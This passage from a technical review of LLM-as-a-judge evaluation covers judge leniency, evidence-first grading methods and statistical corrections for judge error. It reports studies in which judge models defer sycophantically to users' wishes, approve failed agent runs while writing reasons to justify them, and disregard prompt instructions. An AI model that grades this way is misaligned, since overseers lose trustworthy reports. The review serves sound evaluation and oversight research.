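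A judge can reasonably give some weight to an explanation. But on average, the explanations didn't clearly improve the judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which they should have done if the judges had been using them to check the answers.

### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word

The best evidence of deference comes from Kim and Khashabi's comparison, Rabby's disputed judgments, and Sharma and colleagues' older feedback experiment. In each, a response changed because of what a person said, with little or no new evidence. "Sycophancy" is a fair name for that, though some of the changes could come from obedience or trust in the user.

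"Sycophancy" fits less well where no user is present. Shah and colleagues' portrait judges, Andrade and colleagues' agent verifiers and the judges that read plausible explanations all gave undeserved approval without any sign that somebody wanted it. "Leniency" describes all of these cases without implying a motive. Anchoring on a low score is a separate problem, since it made judges harsher. The stakes experiment might show favouritism towards the graded model, but it would need a neutral control prompt to establish that.

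One could defend the broader use of "sycophancy" as naming the behaviour's origin if training to please people made judges lenient, but that is still untested.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a judge the same portrait with different notes. The invented scores below show what three kinds of judge might give a portrait that deserves 60.

| Judge | No note | User hopes for a high mark | User hopes for a low mark | Automatic log shows an earlier high mark |
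|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Deferential | 60 | 85 | 35 | 60 |
| Influenced by any note | 60 | 85 | 35 | 85 |

The user's notes should express a wish, not an opinion about the portrait, because an opinion could count as evidence. The low-mark condition matters because a deferential judge should give lower marks when the user wants them. The experiment would also need a neutral note of similar length, to measure the effect of extra text. It would need portraits of varying quality too, to show whether the notes change how strict the judge is or make it worse at telling good portraits from bad.

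If a developer removes users' comments from the prompt, a judge should stop deferring to them, but the lenient judge in the first row would still give 85.

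## Making the judge work out the evidence before it scores

One way to deal with a lenient judge is to have it write down what it expects or sees before it gives a verdict. Andrade and colleagues do this with Self-Grounded Verification, and Zou and colleagues do it with BIRCH. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) presents another such method, Proof-Before-Preference, and *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) presents a judge of the same name that works through a built-in chain of steps.

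| Method | What the judge sees first | What it writes first | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Grounded Verification | The task and the opening screen | How such a task is usually done | Reads the whole session alongside this description and gives a verdict |
| BIRCH | A picture, a question and two answers | Corrected versions of both answers, merged into one | Compares each original answer with the merged one |
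| Proof-Before-Preference | A document and two summaries | Notes on each summary, with quotations | Scores the summaries from the notes alone, then ranks them |
| MJ1 | A prompt and two responses, with their pictures | What the pictures show, what each response claims, and whether each claim fits | Weighs the responses against set criteria and scores them |

### Describing success before seeing the attempt

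In one of Andrade and colleagues' examples, a web agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, but it never compares prices and stops after putting an item in the cart. An ordinary verifier approved the run and wrote reasoning to justify it. With Self-Grounded Verification, the same model first described how people normally do such tasks, without seeing what the agent did. It then read the session, identified the missing price comparison and rejected the run.

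The table below covers the web and desktop tasks together. The last column gives d′, the previous section's measure of how well a judge separates good work from bad, calculated here from the published rates.

| Verifier | TPR, before → after | TNR, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 → 85 | 78 → 87 | 1.85 → 2.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88 | 55 → 76 | 1.68 → 1.88 |
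| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 → 92 | 40 → 65 | 1.50 → 1.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 → 89 | 44 → 54 | 1.25 → 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 → 90 | 34 → 51 | 1.34 → 1.31 |

All five verifiers caught more failures. The first three also became better at telling failures from successes. For Llama 4 Maverick and Flash-Lite, d′ hardly changed, which suggests that the method mostly made them stricter. A developer could probably get a similar effect from those two by raising the pass mark.

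Part of the drop in TPR is arguably an improvement. The benchmark's scripts pass an agent that buys the first search result if that happens to be the cheapest item, while Self-Grounded Verification rejects it because nothing in the session confirms the price. Other rejections are plain mistakes. In one task, either Ohio or Pennsylvania was an acceptable answer, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to comply.

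The method depends on separating the two steps. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash normally had a TNR of 47 percent. When Andrade and colleagues asked for the description and the verdict in a single reply, with the session already in view, the TNR rose only to 49 percent. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised it to 67 percent, and using a dedicated prompt for the description raised it to 71 percent. They argue that a model that has already seen the session tends to describe the task in a way that fits what the agent did.

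The quality of the description matters less. The TNR was still 69 percent when the weaker Flash-Lite wrote the description and 68 percent when Andrade and colleagues added random noise to it. Combining descriptions from three model families raised the TNR to 76 percent, with a TPR of 82 percent. Giving the verifier a web search tool instead of a description lowered its TNR slightly, to 44 percent.

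### What the better verdicts are worth

The earlier calculation for filtering training data showed that only 60 percent of the web runs the ordinary verifier accepted were real successes. With a TPR of 84 percent and a TNR of 71 percent, the share becomes

0.47 × 0.84 / (0.47 × 0.84 + 0.53 × 0.29) ≈ 0.72.

Out of 100 runs, the verifier now accepts about 39 successes and 15 failures, down from 42 and 28, which is a good trade for most purposes. On the desktop tasks, where only 22 percent of runs succeed, the share of accepted runs that are successes rises from about 43 to 58 percent, so about four in ten accepted runs are still failures.

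Supervision by this verifier raised a web agent's success rate from 45 to 54 percent. The agent and verifier together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier. Some of the extra tokens presumably come from the agent doing more work after a rejection, rather than from writing the description. Two older search-based agents that Andrade and colleagues compare against used 4.9 and 9.3 times as many tokens and succeeded on 29 and 34 percent of the tasks.

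The gains were smaller elsewhere. The desktop agent's success rate rose from 22 to 27 percent with Self-Grounded Verification, compared with 24 percent with the ordinary verifier. When the web agent retried tasks after reflecting on earlier attempts, Self-Grounded Verification added up to 10 points, about half of what correct verdicts from the scripts added. The robot arm completed its task in 16 of 50 trials with the method and 12 without a verifier, a difference that could again be due to chance.

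Wrong rejections did little harm in live supervision, where the agent can try again. The verifier sent back correct work on 7.4 percent of the web tasks, but the agent still finished nearly all of them correctly, and only 0.8 percent of tasks turned from success to failure. If the same verifier graded a benchmark or filtered training data, each of those rejections would remain an error.

### Correcting the answers before choosing one

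BIRCH addresses informativeness bias, the preference for the fuller answer. In Zou and colleagues' illustration, one answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747, though the picture doesn't confirm this. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model is uncertain. It also corrects the other answer, merges the two corrected versions into a reference, and compares each original answer with it.

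The results below are for GPT-4o on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. They show how often it agreed with people about the better answer.

| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer is better | Fuller answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as the reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Unlike the ordinary prompt, BIRCH clearly beats the 68 percent a judge would get by always choosing the fuller answer. But GPT-4o still chose the confidently invented answer in more than half of the pairs in the last column.

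The middle row shows why the judge needs to see the answers before it writes the reference. When it answered the question on its own, its reference left out many details that a good answer might include. It then rejected correct details, such as the position of a sign, because they weren't in the reference. According to Zou and colleagues, using a caption of the picture as the reference has the opposite problem, because the judge accepts false details that the caption doesn't address. With a caption, GPT-4o agreed with people on 65.8 percent of pairs, slightly less often than with the ordinary prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro did improve when it used its own answer, from 67.6 to 69.2 percent, but BIRCH raised it to 73.4.

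This seems to contradict the finding from Self-Grounded Verification, where seeing the work first made the reference worse. The results probably differ because the judge has to write something different in each case. A general description of how to buy a product doesn't depend on what the agent did, so seeing the session can only bias it, but a reference for two answers has to cover the details they mention, which the judge can't list before reading them. BIRCH also tells the judge to look for errors, which may counter its tendency to agree with what it reads. Nobody has tested the two designs on the same task, so this is only a plausible explanation.

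BIRCH helps models with good vision the most. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 9.8 points, while LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 3.3. On VL-RewardBench, which has harder pairs, GPT-4o improved from 61.1 to 67.0 percent. BIRCH does the correction and merging in a single extra call, and the time per pair for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

### Locking the evidence

Tapwal and colleagues start from a different worry, that a judge picks a winner because of some irrelevant cue and then invents reasons to match. They tested this in May 2026 with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In most of the experiments, each judge compared two summaries that the same model had written with the same content. The labels changed while the texts stayed fixed:

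- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **True and flipped:** labels attribute one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. In the flipped version they are the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict after the reveal 76 to 85 percent of the time. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference (76 to 82 percent). In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on those four qualities and quotes the text that supports each note, without giving a verdict. It can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each quality from 0 to 5 using only the notes, adds up the scores and ranks the summaries.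 With this method, only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts changed.

Listing criteria without locking any evidence sometimes made the judges less reliable. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the ordinary judges shifted 4 to 11 percent of their verdicts towards it, and the judges with criteria shifted 9 to 14 percent. Judges with locked notes shifted at most 2 percent.

A judge that called every pair a tie would get even better results than these. Proof-Before-Preference came fairly close, calling ties in 82 to 94 percent of the blind comparisons. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was usually the right answer. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of whether the method can still pick out a summary that really is better, which is what most people want from a judge.

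The ordinary judges never declared a tie in these comparisons. The published prompt allows ties, but the paper elsewhere describes the judges as forced to pick a side. If they were, some of the gap between the methods comes from the rules rather than the evidence.

The measurements of invented reasons are also questionable. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations given with and without misleading labels, in cases where the verdict stayed the same, and report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81. On their scale, that means a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. Two explanations of the same choice should be fairly similar, and text embeddings rarely produce values that low even for unrelated texts, so the calculation is probably wrong. They also didn't measure the method's cost or how much the results vary between runs.

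Even when a judge identifies the evidence correctly, its verdict may not match that evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that check claims against evidence and answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, four judges picked one side in 21 to 48 percent of cases, even though the prompt told them not to and gave three examples. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation and an exception for some patients with lung disease, but a panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

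When Xu asked two of the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed, they said it was for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Making the judge break the problem down for itself reduced the errors, but a substantial number remained, and the judge also called some one-sided evidence conflicting. No one has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a developer who asks for evidence first should also check that the verdict matches it, for example by using a fixed rule to compute the score from the individual findings.

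### Splitting the work into small checks

Such a rule can be applied to the judge's answers to a list of yes-or-no checks. For the portrait of the silver-haired woman, the judge would answer separately whether the hair is silver, whether the eyes are red, whether there is armour, and whether there is a scar. For the dark-haired man in a robe, all four answers would be no, and a score of 90 would plainly contradict them.

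Before it scores the responses, Kumar and colleagues' judge, MJ1, describes the pictures. They argue that the description should come first because models pay less attention to an image as their reply gets longer. MJ1 then splits each response into claims and marks whether each one is consistent with the description.

They first tried these steps as a prompt, without training, on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on comparisons of edited images and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 items, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The smaller gain could easily be chance, and the larger one might be too.

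Training had a bigger effect. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example judgments, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for following the format, choosing the response people preferred, and reversing its choice when the two responses swapped places. To check for the reversal, they swapped the labels throughout the judge's notes and had it redo only the evaluation and scores. Before they added this reward, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second.

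The trained judge reached 77.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini-3-Pro, although it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Later models seem to have caught up, since Khanbayov and Kurban put the strongest model at 75 to 80 percent and people above 90 in October 2026. The main results don't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of training on human preferences. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the reward with observations that are consistent but unrelated to the picture.

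*Grounding the Score* (2026) gives a clearer idea of how much written observations add. Its judge uses a structured list of visual evidence to grade reasoning about images.

| What the judge has | Average score |
|---|---|
| Image and list of visual evidence | 67.5 |
| Image only | 64.1 |
| List only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

The list adds 3.3 points when the judge can also see the image. Removing the image lowers the result by 12.5 points even if the list stays, so written notes help but can't adequately replace the image. A plain caption without the image scored 52.5, slightly worse than the list.

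More checks also mean more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all four questions about the portrait right 81 percent of the time. If the description has 40 features, it will get them all right only 13 percent of the time. These mistakes matter little if the score is the share of features found, because two wrong answers out of 40 move it by at most 5 points. But if one missing feature is enough to fail a portrait, the judge will wrongly fail most portraits that have all 40.

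### Quotations that a program can check

If a judge has to quote its evidence exactly, a simple text search can check whether the quotations are real. *TenetBench* (2026) uses a judge that looks for violations of professional codes of ethics in Russian-language answers. Each time the judge reports a breach of a prohibition, it has to quote the offending part of the answer verbatim.

A strict search found only 62.3 percent of the judge's 1,343 quotations in the answers. Most of the rest were harmless, because the judge had left out formatting symbols in 288 cases and shortened or reordered the text in 133. The other 85, about 6 percent of the total, weren't in the answer at all. A check like this will reject hundreds of good verdicts unless it strips the formatting first.

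A real quotation may still fail to support the verdict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has a second judge check for this in medical claims that cite clinical guidelines. The prompt allows only the quotation as support, not the judge's own knowledge. The judge must give its reasons before its verdict, and if it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. If any point in a claim is contradicted, the whole claim counts as contradicted.

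The rule for undecided cases directly counters leniency, and developers could easily copy it into other prompts. It makes sense when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection, as it usually does in medicine. It will cause some wrong rejections, so a developer should measure the true positive rate before and after adding it.

Quotations are harder to use with pictures. A judge could mark the region that shows the scar, but a program can only confirm that the region exists. A person or a model still has to decide whether it contains a scar.

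### Evidence from tools and records

A tool can supply facts that the judge would otherwise have to work out. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested this with a model that judged whether mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, faithfully expressed the originals in ordinary language. The proof checker could prove some of the statements false or self-contradictory. Adding this evidence to the judge's prompt barely changed its accuracy, which was 84.0 percent with the evidence and 84.5 percent without it.

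The judge had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements that the checker refuted or found contradictory. Letting the checker overrule the judge worked a little better, changing seven verdicts and improving five of them. The checker was accurate but rarely flagged anything. On the graduate-level statements, it flagged 8 and was right about 7, while the judge flagged 78 and was right about 40.

An incomplete record can make a judge worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had judges check whether cited documents were still in force, using the publisher's record of replacements. When the record was correct, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed the entries for some documents, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations among them than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment.

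This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement had been recorded. The judges evidently took the lack of evidence as a sign that the document was current. When the researchers added a label saying that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their earlier performance, including their earlier false alarms. A judge could make the same mistake when an object detector misses the scar in a portrait, so it would be sensible to tell the judge what a tool can fail to find.

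### When the judge misreads the input

All of these methods depend on the judge reading its input correctly. If it mistakes a strand of hair for a scar, it will write "scar on the left cheek" in its notes, answer yes to the question about the scar, and give a score that agrees with both. The rationale will look well grounded, and comparing it with the score won't reveal the error.

Andrade and colleagues found such errors behind many of the failures that remained. In one web task, the agent had to count the red keys in a picture and post a comment. The verifier detected that the agent had stopped too early, but missed that the agent had miscounted the keys and was commenting in the wrong place. Information about how the task should go didn't help the verifier count the keys. The researchers suggest adding specialist models for counting objects and recognising parts of the screen, but haven't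 tested this.

BIRCH has the same weakness. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the correctness of the merged references. Gemini-2.5-Flash's references averaged 4.38, against 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original answers, while those from the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. GPT-5 may favour fuller answers, so these scores could be too high. Zou and colleagues also report that the judge sometimes leaves in a false claim because it is informative, and sometimes writes an accurate reference but still prefers the wrong answer.

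One way around this is to have people supply the evidence. In *EviSafe* (2026), which tests how models handle safety risks in pictures, the GPT-5.4 judge compares the model's output with a reference annotation of the correct decision and the evidence for it, without seeing the picture. In an audit of 200 records, the judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5 percent of the decisions and 84.3 percent of the evidence ratings. This method prevents the judge from misreading the picture, but someone has to annotate every item, and the judge can't catch a false detail that the annotation doesn't cover. Annotating every item is practical for a fixed benchmark of a few thousand pictures, but hardly for 173,810 portraits or for the new outputs that a model produces during training.

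## Checking a judge and correcting its results

A team that can't label every output can still label a few hundred, measure how often the judge gets them wrong, and use those error rates to decide how much to trust its other verdicts.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The usual check is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. The lenient judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 96 percent and a TNR of 25 percent, agrees with people 91 percent of the time when 92.5 percent of the work is good. But if it handed out the same number of approvals at random, it would still agree with them 88 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

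κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.907 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.24.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judges on three text-only benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o matched 67 percent of the labels, but its kappa was 0.31 because guessing would match about half. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96 percent, with a kappa of 0.88.

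Their most striking result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance, but chance doesn't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since the raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them. On the other two benchmarks, the average gaps are about 24 and 10 points, and chance explains most of them.

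A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Repeating the same test is also a weak check, because a biased judge can give consistent results. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, when the figure should have been close to 50. A lenient judge can likewise approve the same bad work every time.

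Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a strict judge and a lenient one can have the same value. The true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are still necessary.

### When the human labels disagree

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and then compare the judge's agreement with that label to the agreement between individual people. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating and so is easier to agree with.

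He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for ordered scales and more than two raters. Mistral Large's ratings of code readability had an agreement of 0.28 with the median, compared with 0.23 between people. But a held-out person's agreement with the median was 0.40. The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant with only 124 pieces of code, but the judge no longer appeared to agree with the median more than a person did.

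Looking only at disputed items can also mislead, because choosing items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look bad next to anyone else. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43 on code summaries whose three raters all disagreed about how well the summary covered the code. But when He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place and selected the items on which the other two raters disagreed, that person also seemed to win, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Choosing items on which raters agree makes them look better, so the perfect human agreement on unanimous items exaggerates how far judges fall short there.

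The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement over the older judges, and over all items they scored below the held-out person in every comparison. A team validating a judge should therefore keep each person's label, so it can measure how well a person would do on the same test.

### What a panel can and can't fix

A possible remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges. Jain and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with their 14 judges of programming feedback. A simple majority vote rejected only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid, rejected 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

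They also used each method to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. Across the six models with human labels, the largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 14.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto after data repair. Much of the majority vote's error came from formatting, because nearly 10 percent of the verdicts were missing or unusable and were counted as votes against the feedback. Repairing most of them reduced the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points. Developers should count unreadable verdicts separately before attributing errors to the judge's assessments.

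The veto's error is small partly by luck, because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel. If 93 percent of the feedback is valid, the veto wrongly rejects about 4 percent of all items and wrongly accepts about 5 percent. If only 60 percent were valid and the veto's error rates stayed the same, its estimate of the valid share would be 85 percent. Jain and colleagues also used the labelled data to choose four as the threshold, so the veto might do worse on new data.

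Fourteen independent judges would have done much better. If each rejected 25 percent of the invalid feedback and 4 percent of the valid feedback, a four-vote veto would catch about 48 percent of the invalid feedback and wrongly reject only 0.2 percent of the valid feedback. The real panel did worse on both measures because its members tended to make the same mistakes. A single-vote veto would catch about three quarters of the invalid feedback but could reject up to 42 percent of the valid feedback.

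Adding judges has limited value for the same reason. If each judge's random error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k judges has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, averaging 14 judges reduces the variance from σ² to 0.54σ², and averaging a thousand would still leave about 0.5σ². Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds ten points for a confident tone, the average score is also ten points higher.

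Checking whether AI judges agree with one another won't reveal a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example. Contreras had 25 models fill in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three AI judges rate samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's, or 0.26 after correcting for noise in the questionnaire and the human ratings. The judges may share the models' idea of what a helpful assistant looks like.

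The evidence is thin, though. The pattern appeared on one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for multiple tests, and Contreras calls it suggestive. On verbosity, the self-descriptions matched people's ratings better than the judges' scores did.

### Working back from the judge's score to the true one

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the average without fixing any individual verdict. As before, if g is the true share of good outputs, the share the judge accepts is

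P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for g gives

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the denominator is 0.21:

| Share the judge accepts | Corrected share of good outputs |
|---|---|
| 88% | 62% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 94% | 90% |
| 97% | 105% |

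Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in P by almost five. A small fluctuation in P can therefore look like a large change in quality, or produce an impossible answer, as in the last row.

Errors in the estimated TPR and TNR also affect the corrected result. Suppose the judge accepts 88 percent of the work and its TPR is really 0.94, not 0.96. The corrected share of good work is then 68 percent instead of 62. The correction therefore needs a precise TPR even when the judge's more obvious flaw is a low TNR, especially when most of the work is good.

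### How uncertain the corrected score is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides a confidence interval that includes all three sources of error. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

where n is the number of outputs the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good outputs.

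Suppose the judge above grades 1,000 outputs and accepts 88 percent, and people have labelled 384 bad and 384 good outputs to measure how often it accepts each kind. The corrected estimate of the share of good outputs is 62 percent, plus or minus about 14 points. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the margin would be about 10 points. The estimate would be more precise if people instead labelled 768 randomly chosen outputs and ignored the judge, with a margin of about 3.4 points.

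If a judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be at least about 85 percent for the correction to improve on human labels alone. When both are 90 percent, the correction does so only if between 17 and 83 percent of the outputs are good. These thresholds assume a large labelled set and unlimited judged outputs. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

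Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without the division. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its basic form. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the team subtracts the amount by which the judge's average exceeds theirs on that sample from the judge's average on the remaining outputs. If the judge accepts 87 percent of the sample, people accept 61 percent of it, and the judge accepts 88 percent of the remaining outputs, the estimate is 88 − (87 − 61) = 62 percent.

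A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts add little information, so a poor judge does little harm. But unlimited verdicts from the lenient judge above would help only about as much as collecting 11 percent more human labels. With a judge whose rates are both 90 percent, they would help about as much as having 2.7 times as many human labels.

Researchers have extended this approach to several common uses:

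- *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers search results, where people label single documents but the score belongs to a whole query.
- *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives each model a range of plausible ranks.
- *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package, evalstats, for small samples. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its tests kept their intended false-positive rate even when several judge biases combined.

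The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels to run its tests. This minimum is not a recommended sample size, since an estimate from 15 labels alone can have a margin of error of about 25 points.

These methods can correct a benchmark average, but none of them identifies which verdicts are wrong, so a developer who trains on the outputs the judge accepted still trains on the bad ones.

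### Correcting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues also fitted the acceptance formula to all their judges together. They had 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of 14 writers with 14 judges, and searched for the 42 values that best explained them. These values were each writer's share of valid feedback and each judge's TPR and TNR. Human labels for some of the writers constrained the estimates.

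Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a pool of good writers and strict judges can produce the same acceptance rates as a pool of worse writers and lenient judges. With labels for one writer, the regression did as well as the best panel, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

The regression's error of 1.2 points is an average over six tests, each fitted on five of the labelled writers and tested on the sixth. The veto's 2.8 is the worst of six, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the regression's advantage. The writers were also very similar, with five of them between 92.8 and 95.4 percent valid. Guessing that each writer matched the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression does better than that, but nobody has shown that it would work as well on a model whose feedback was 60 percent valid.

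### When error rates change between systems

The regression assumes that a judge's true positive and true negative rates are the same for every system it judges, but Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers catch a smaller share of failures when the agent is stronger.

Suppose a team measures a TNR of 63 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on weaker web agents, then uses that figure to correct the judge's score for a stronger agent. On the stronger agent's runs, the judge's TNR is only 47 percent. The agent actually succeeds on 47 percent of its runs, but with a TPR of 90 percent, the judge accepts about 70 percent of them. The correction lowers this estimate to 63 percent. Most of the error remains, and the team would probably conclude that its new agent is much better than it is.

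A comparison of two models can even favor the less accurate one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
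| Correction, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's true positive rate and true negative rate added up to 1.09 for Gemma, where 1 means no better than chance, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates was less accurate than leaving them uncorrected, and produced a wrong result with high confidence. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

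*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays valid when the share of good outputs changes, while basic prediction-powered inference can become biased if that share differs between the labelled sample and the outputs being evaluated. Fiedler prefers PPI++ for comparing models because it uses labels from each one. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a single system whose workload gets harder or easier while the judge's error rates stay the same. For comparing two systems, it's safer to label outputs from both, and to make no firm claim if the judge's accuracy is close to chance on either one.

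### Small changes to the scoring prompt

The error rates depend on the judge's prompt as well as its model. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5, then changed details of the prompt that shouldn't affect the scores. They also added a reference answer marked as deserving full marks, which should affect them. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

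| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Full-mark reference answer | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

The first three changes altered many of GPT-4o's individual scores but hardly affected its accuracy. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 before the changes and between 0.56 and 0.58 after them. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as letter grades or a reversed rubric. The gains were small and varied between judges, however, so a developer would do better to pick one clear format and keep it.

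The reference answer was more useful. When it was marked as worth 5, the judges' scores consistently had among the highest correlations with human scores. When it was marked as worth 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to that number, so a mediocre reference answer can pull a judge's other scores towards its own.

### An audit in order

These checks, together with the experiments from earlier sections, suggest the following order for an audit:

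1. Collect outputs from the system the judge will actually grade, including plenty of bad ones. Have at least two people label each output independently, and keep their separate labels.
2. Report TPR and TNR separately, with confidence intervals and the number of unreadable verdicts. If the judge compares two systems, report the rates for each.
3. If the task involves images, remove the image, then swap in an unrelated one. Count how many verdicts change and in which direction.
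4. Plant errors in good outputs and make harmless edits to the same outputs. The judge should lower its score for the errors much more often than for the harmless edits.
5. Remove earlier scores, authors' names, users' opinions and any mention of consequences from the prompt. If the judge needs some of this information, test it with and without that text, and with neutral text of similar length.
6. Repeat the checks whenever the judge model, the prompt or the system being graded changes.
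7. Send doubtful cases to people, along with a random sample of approvals.

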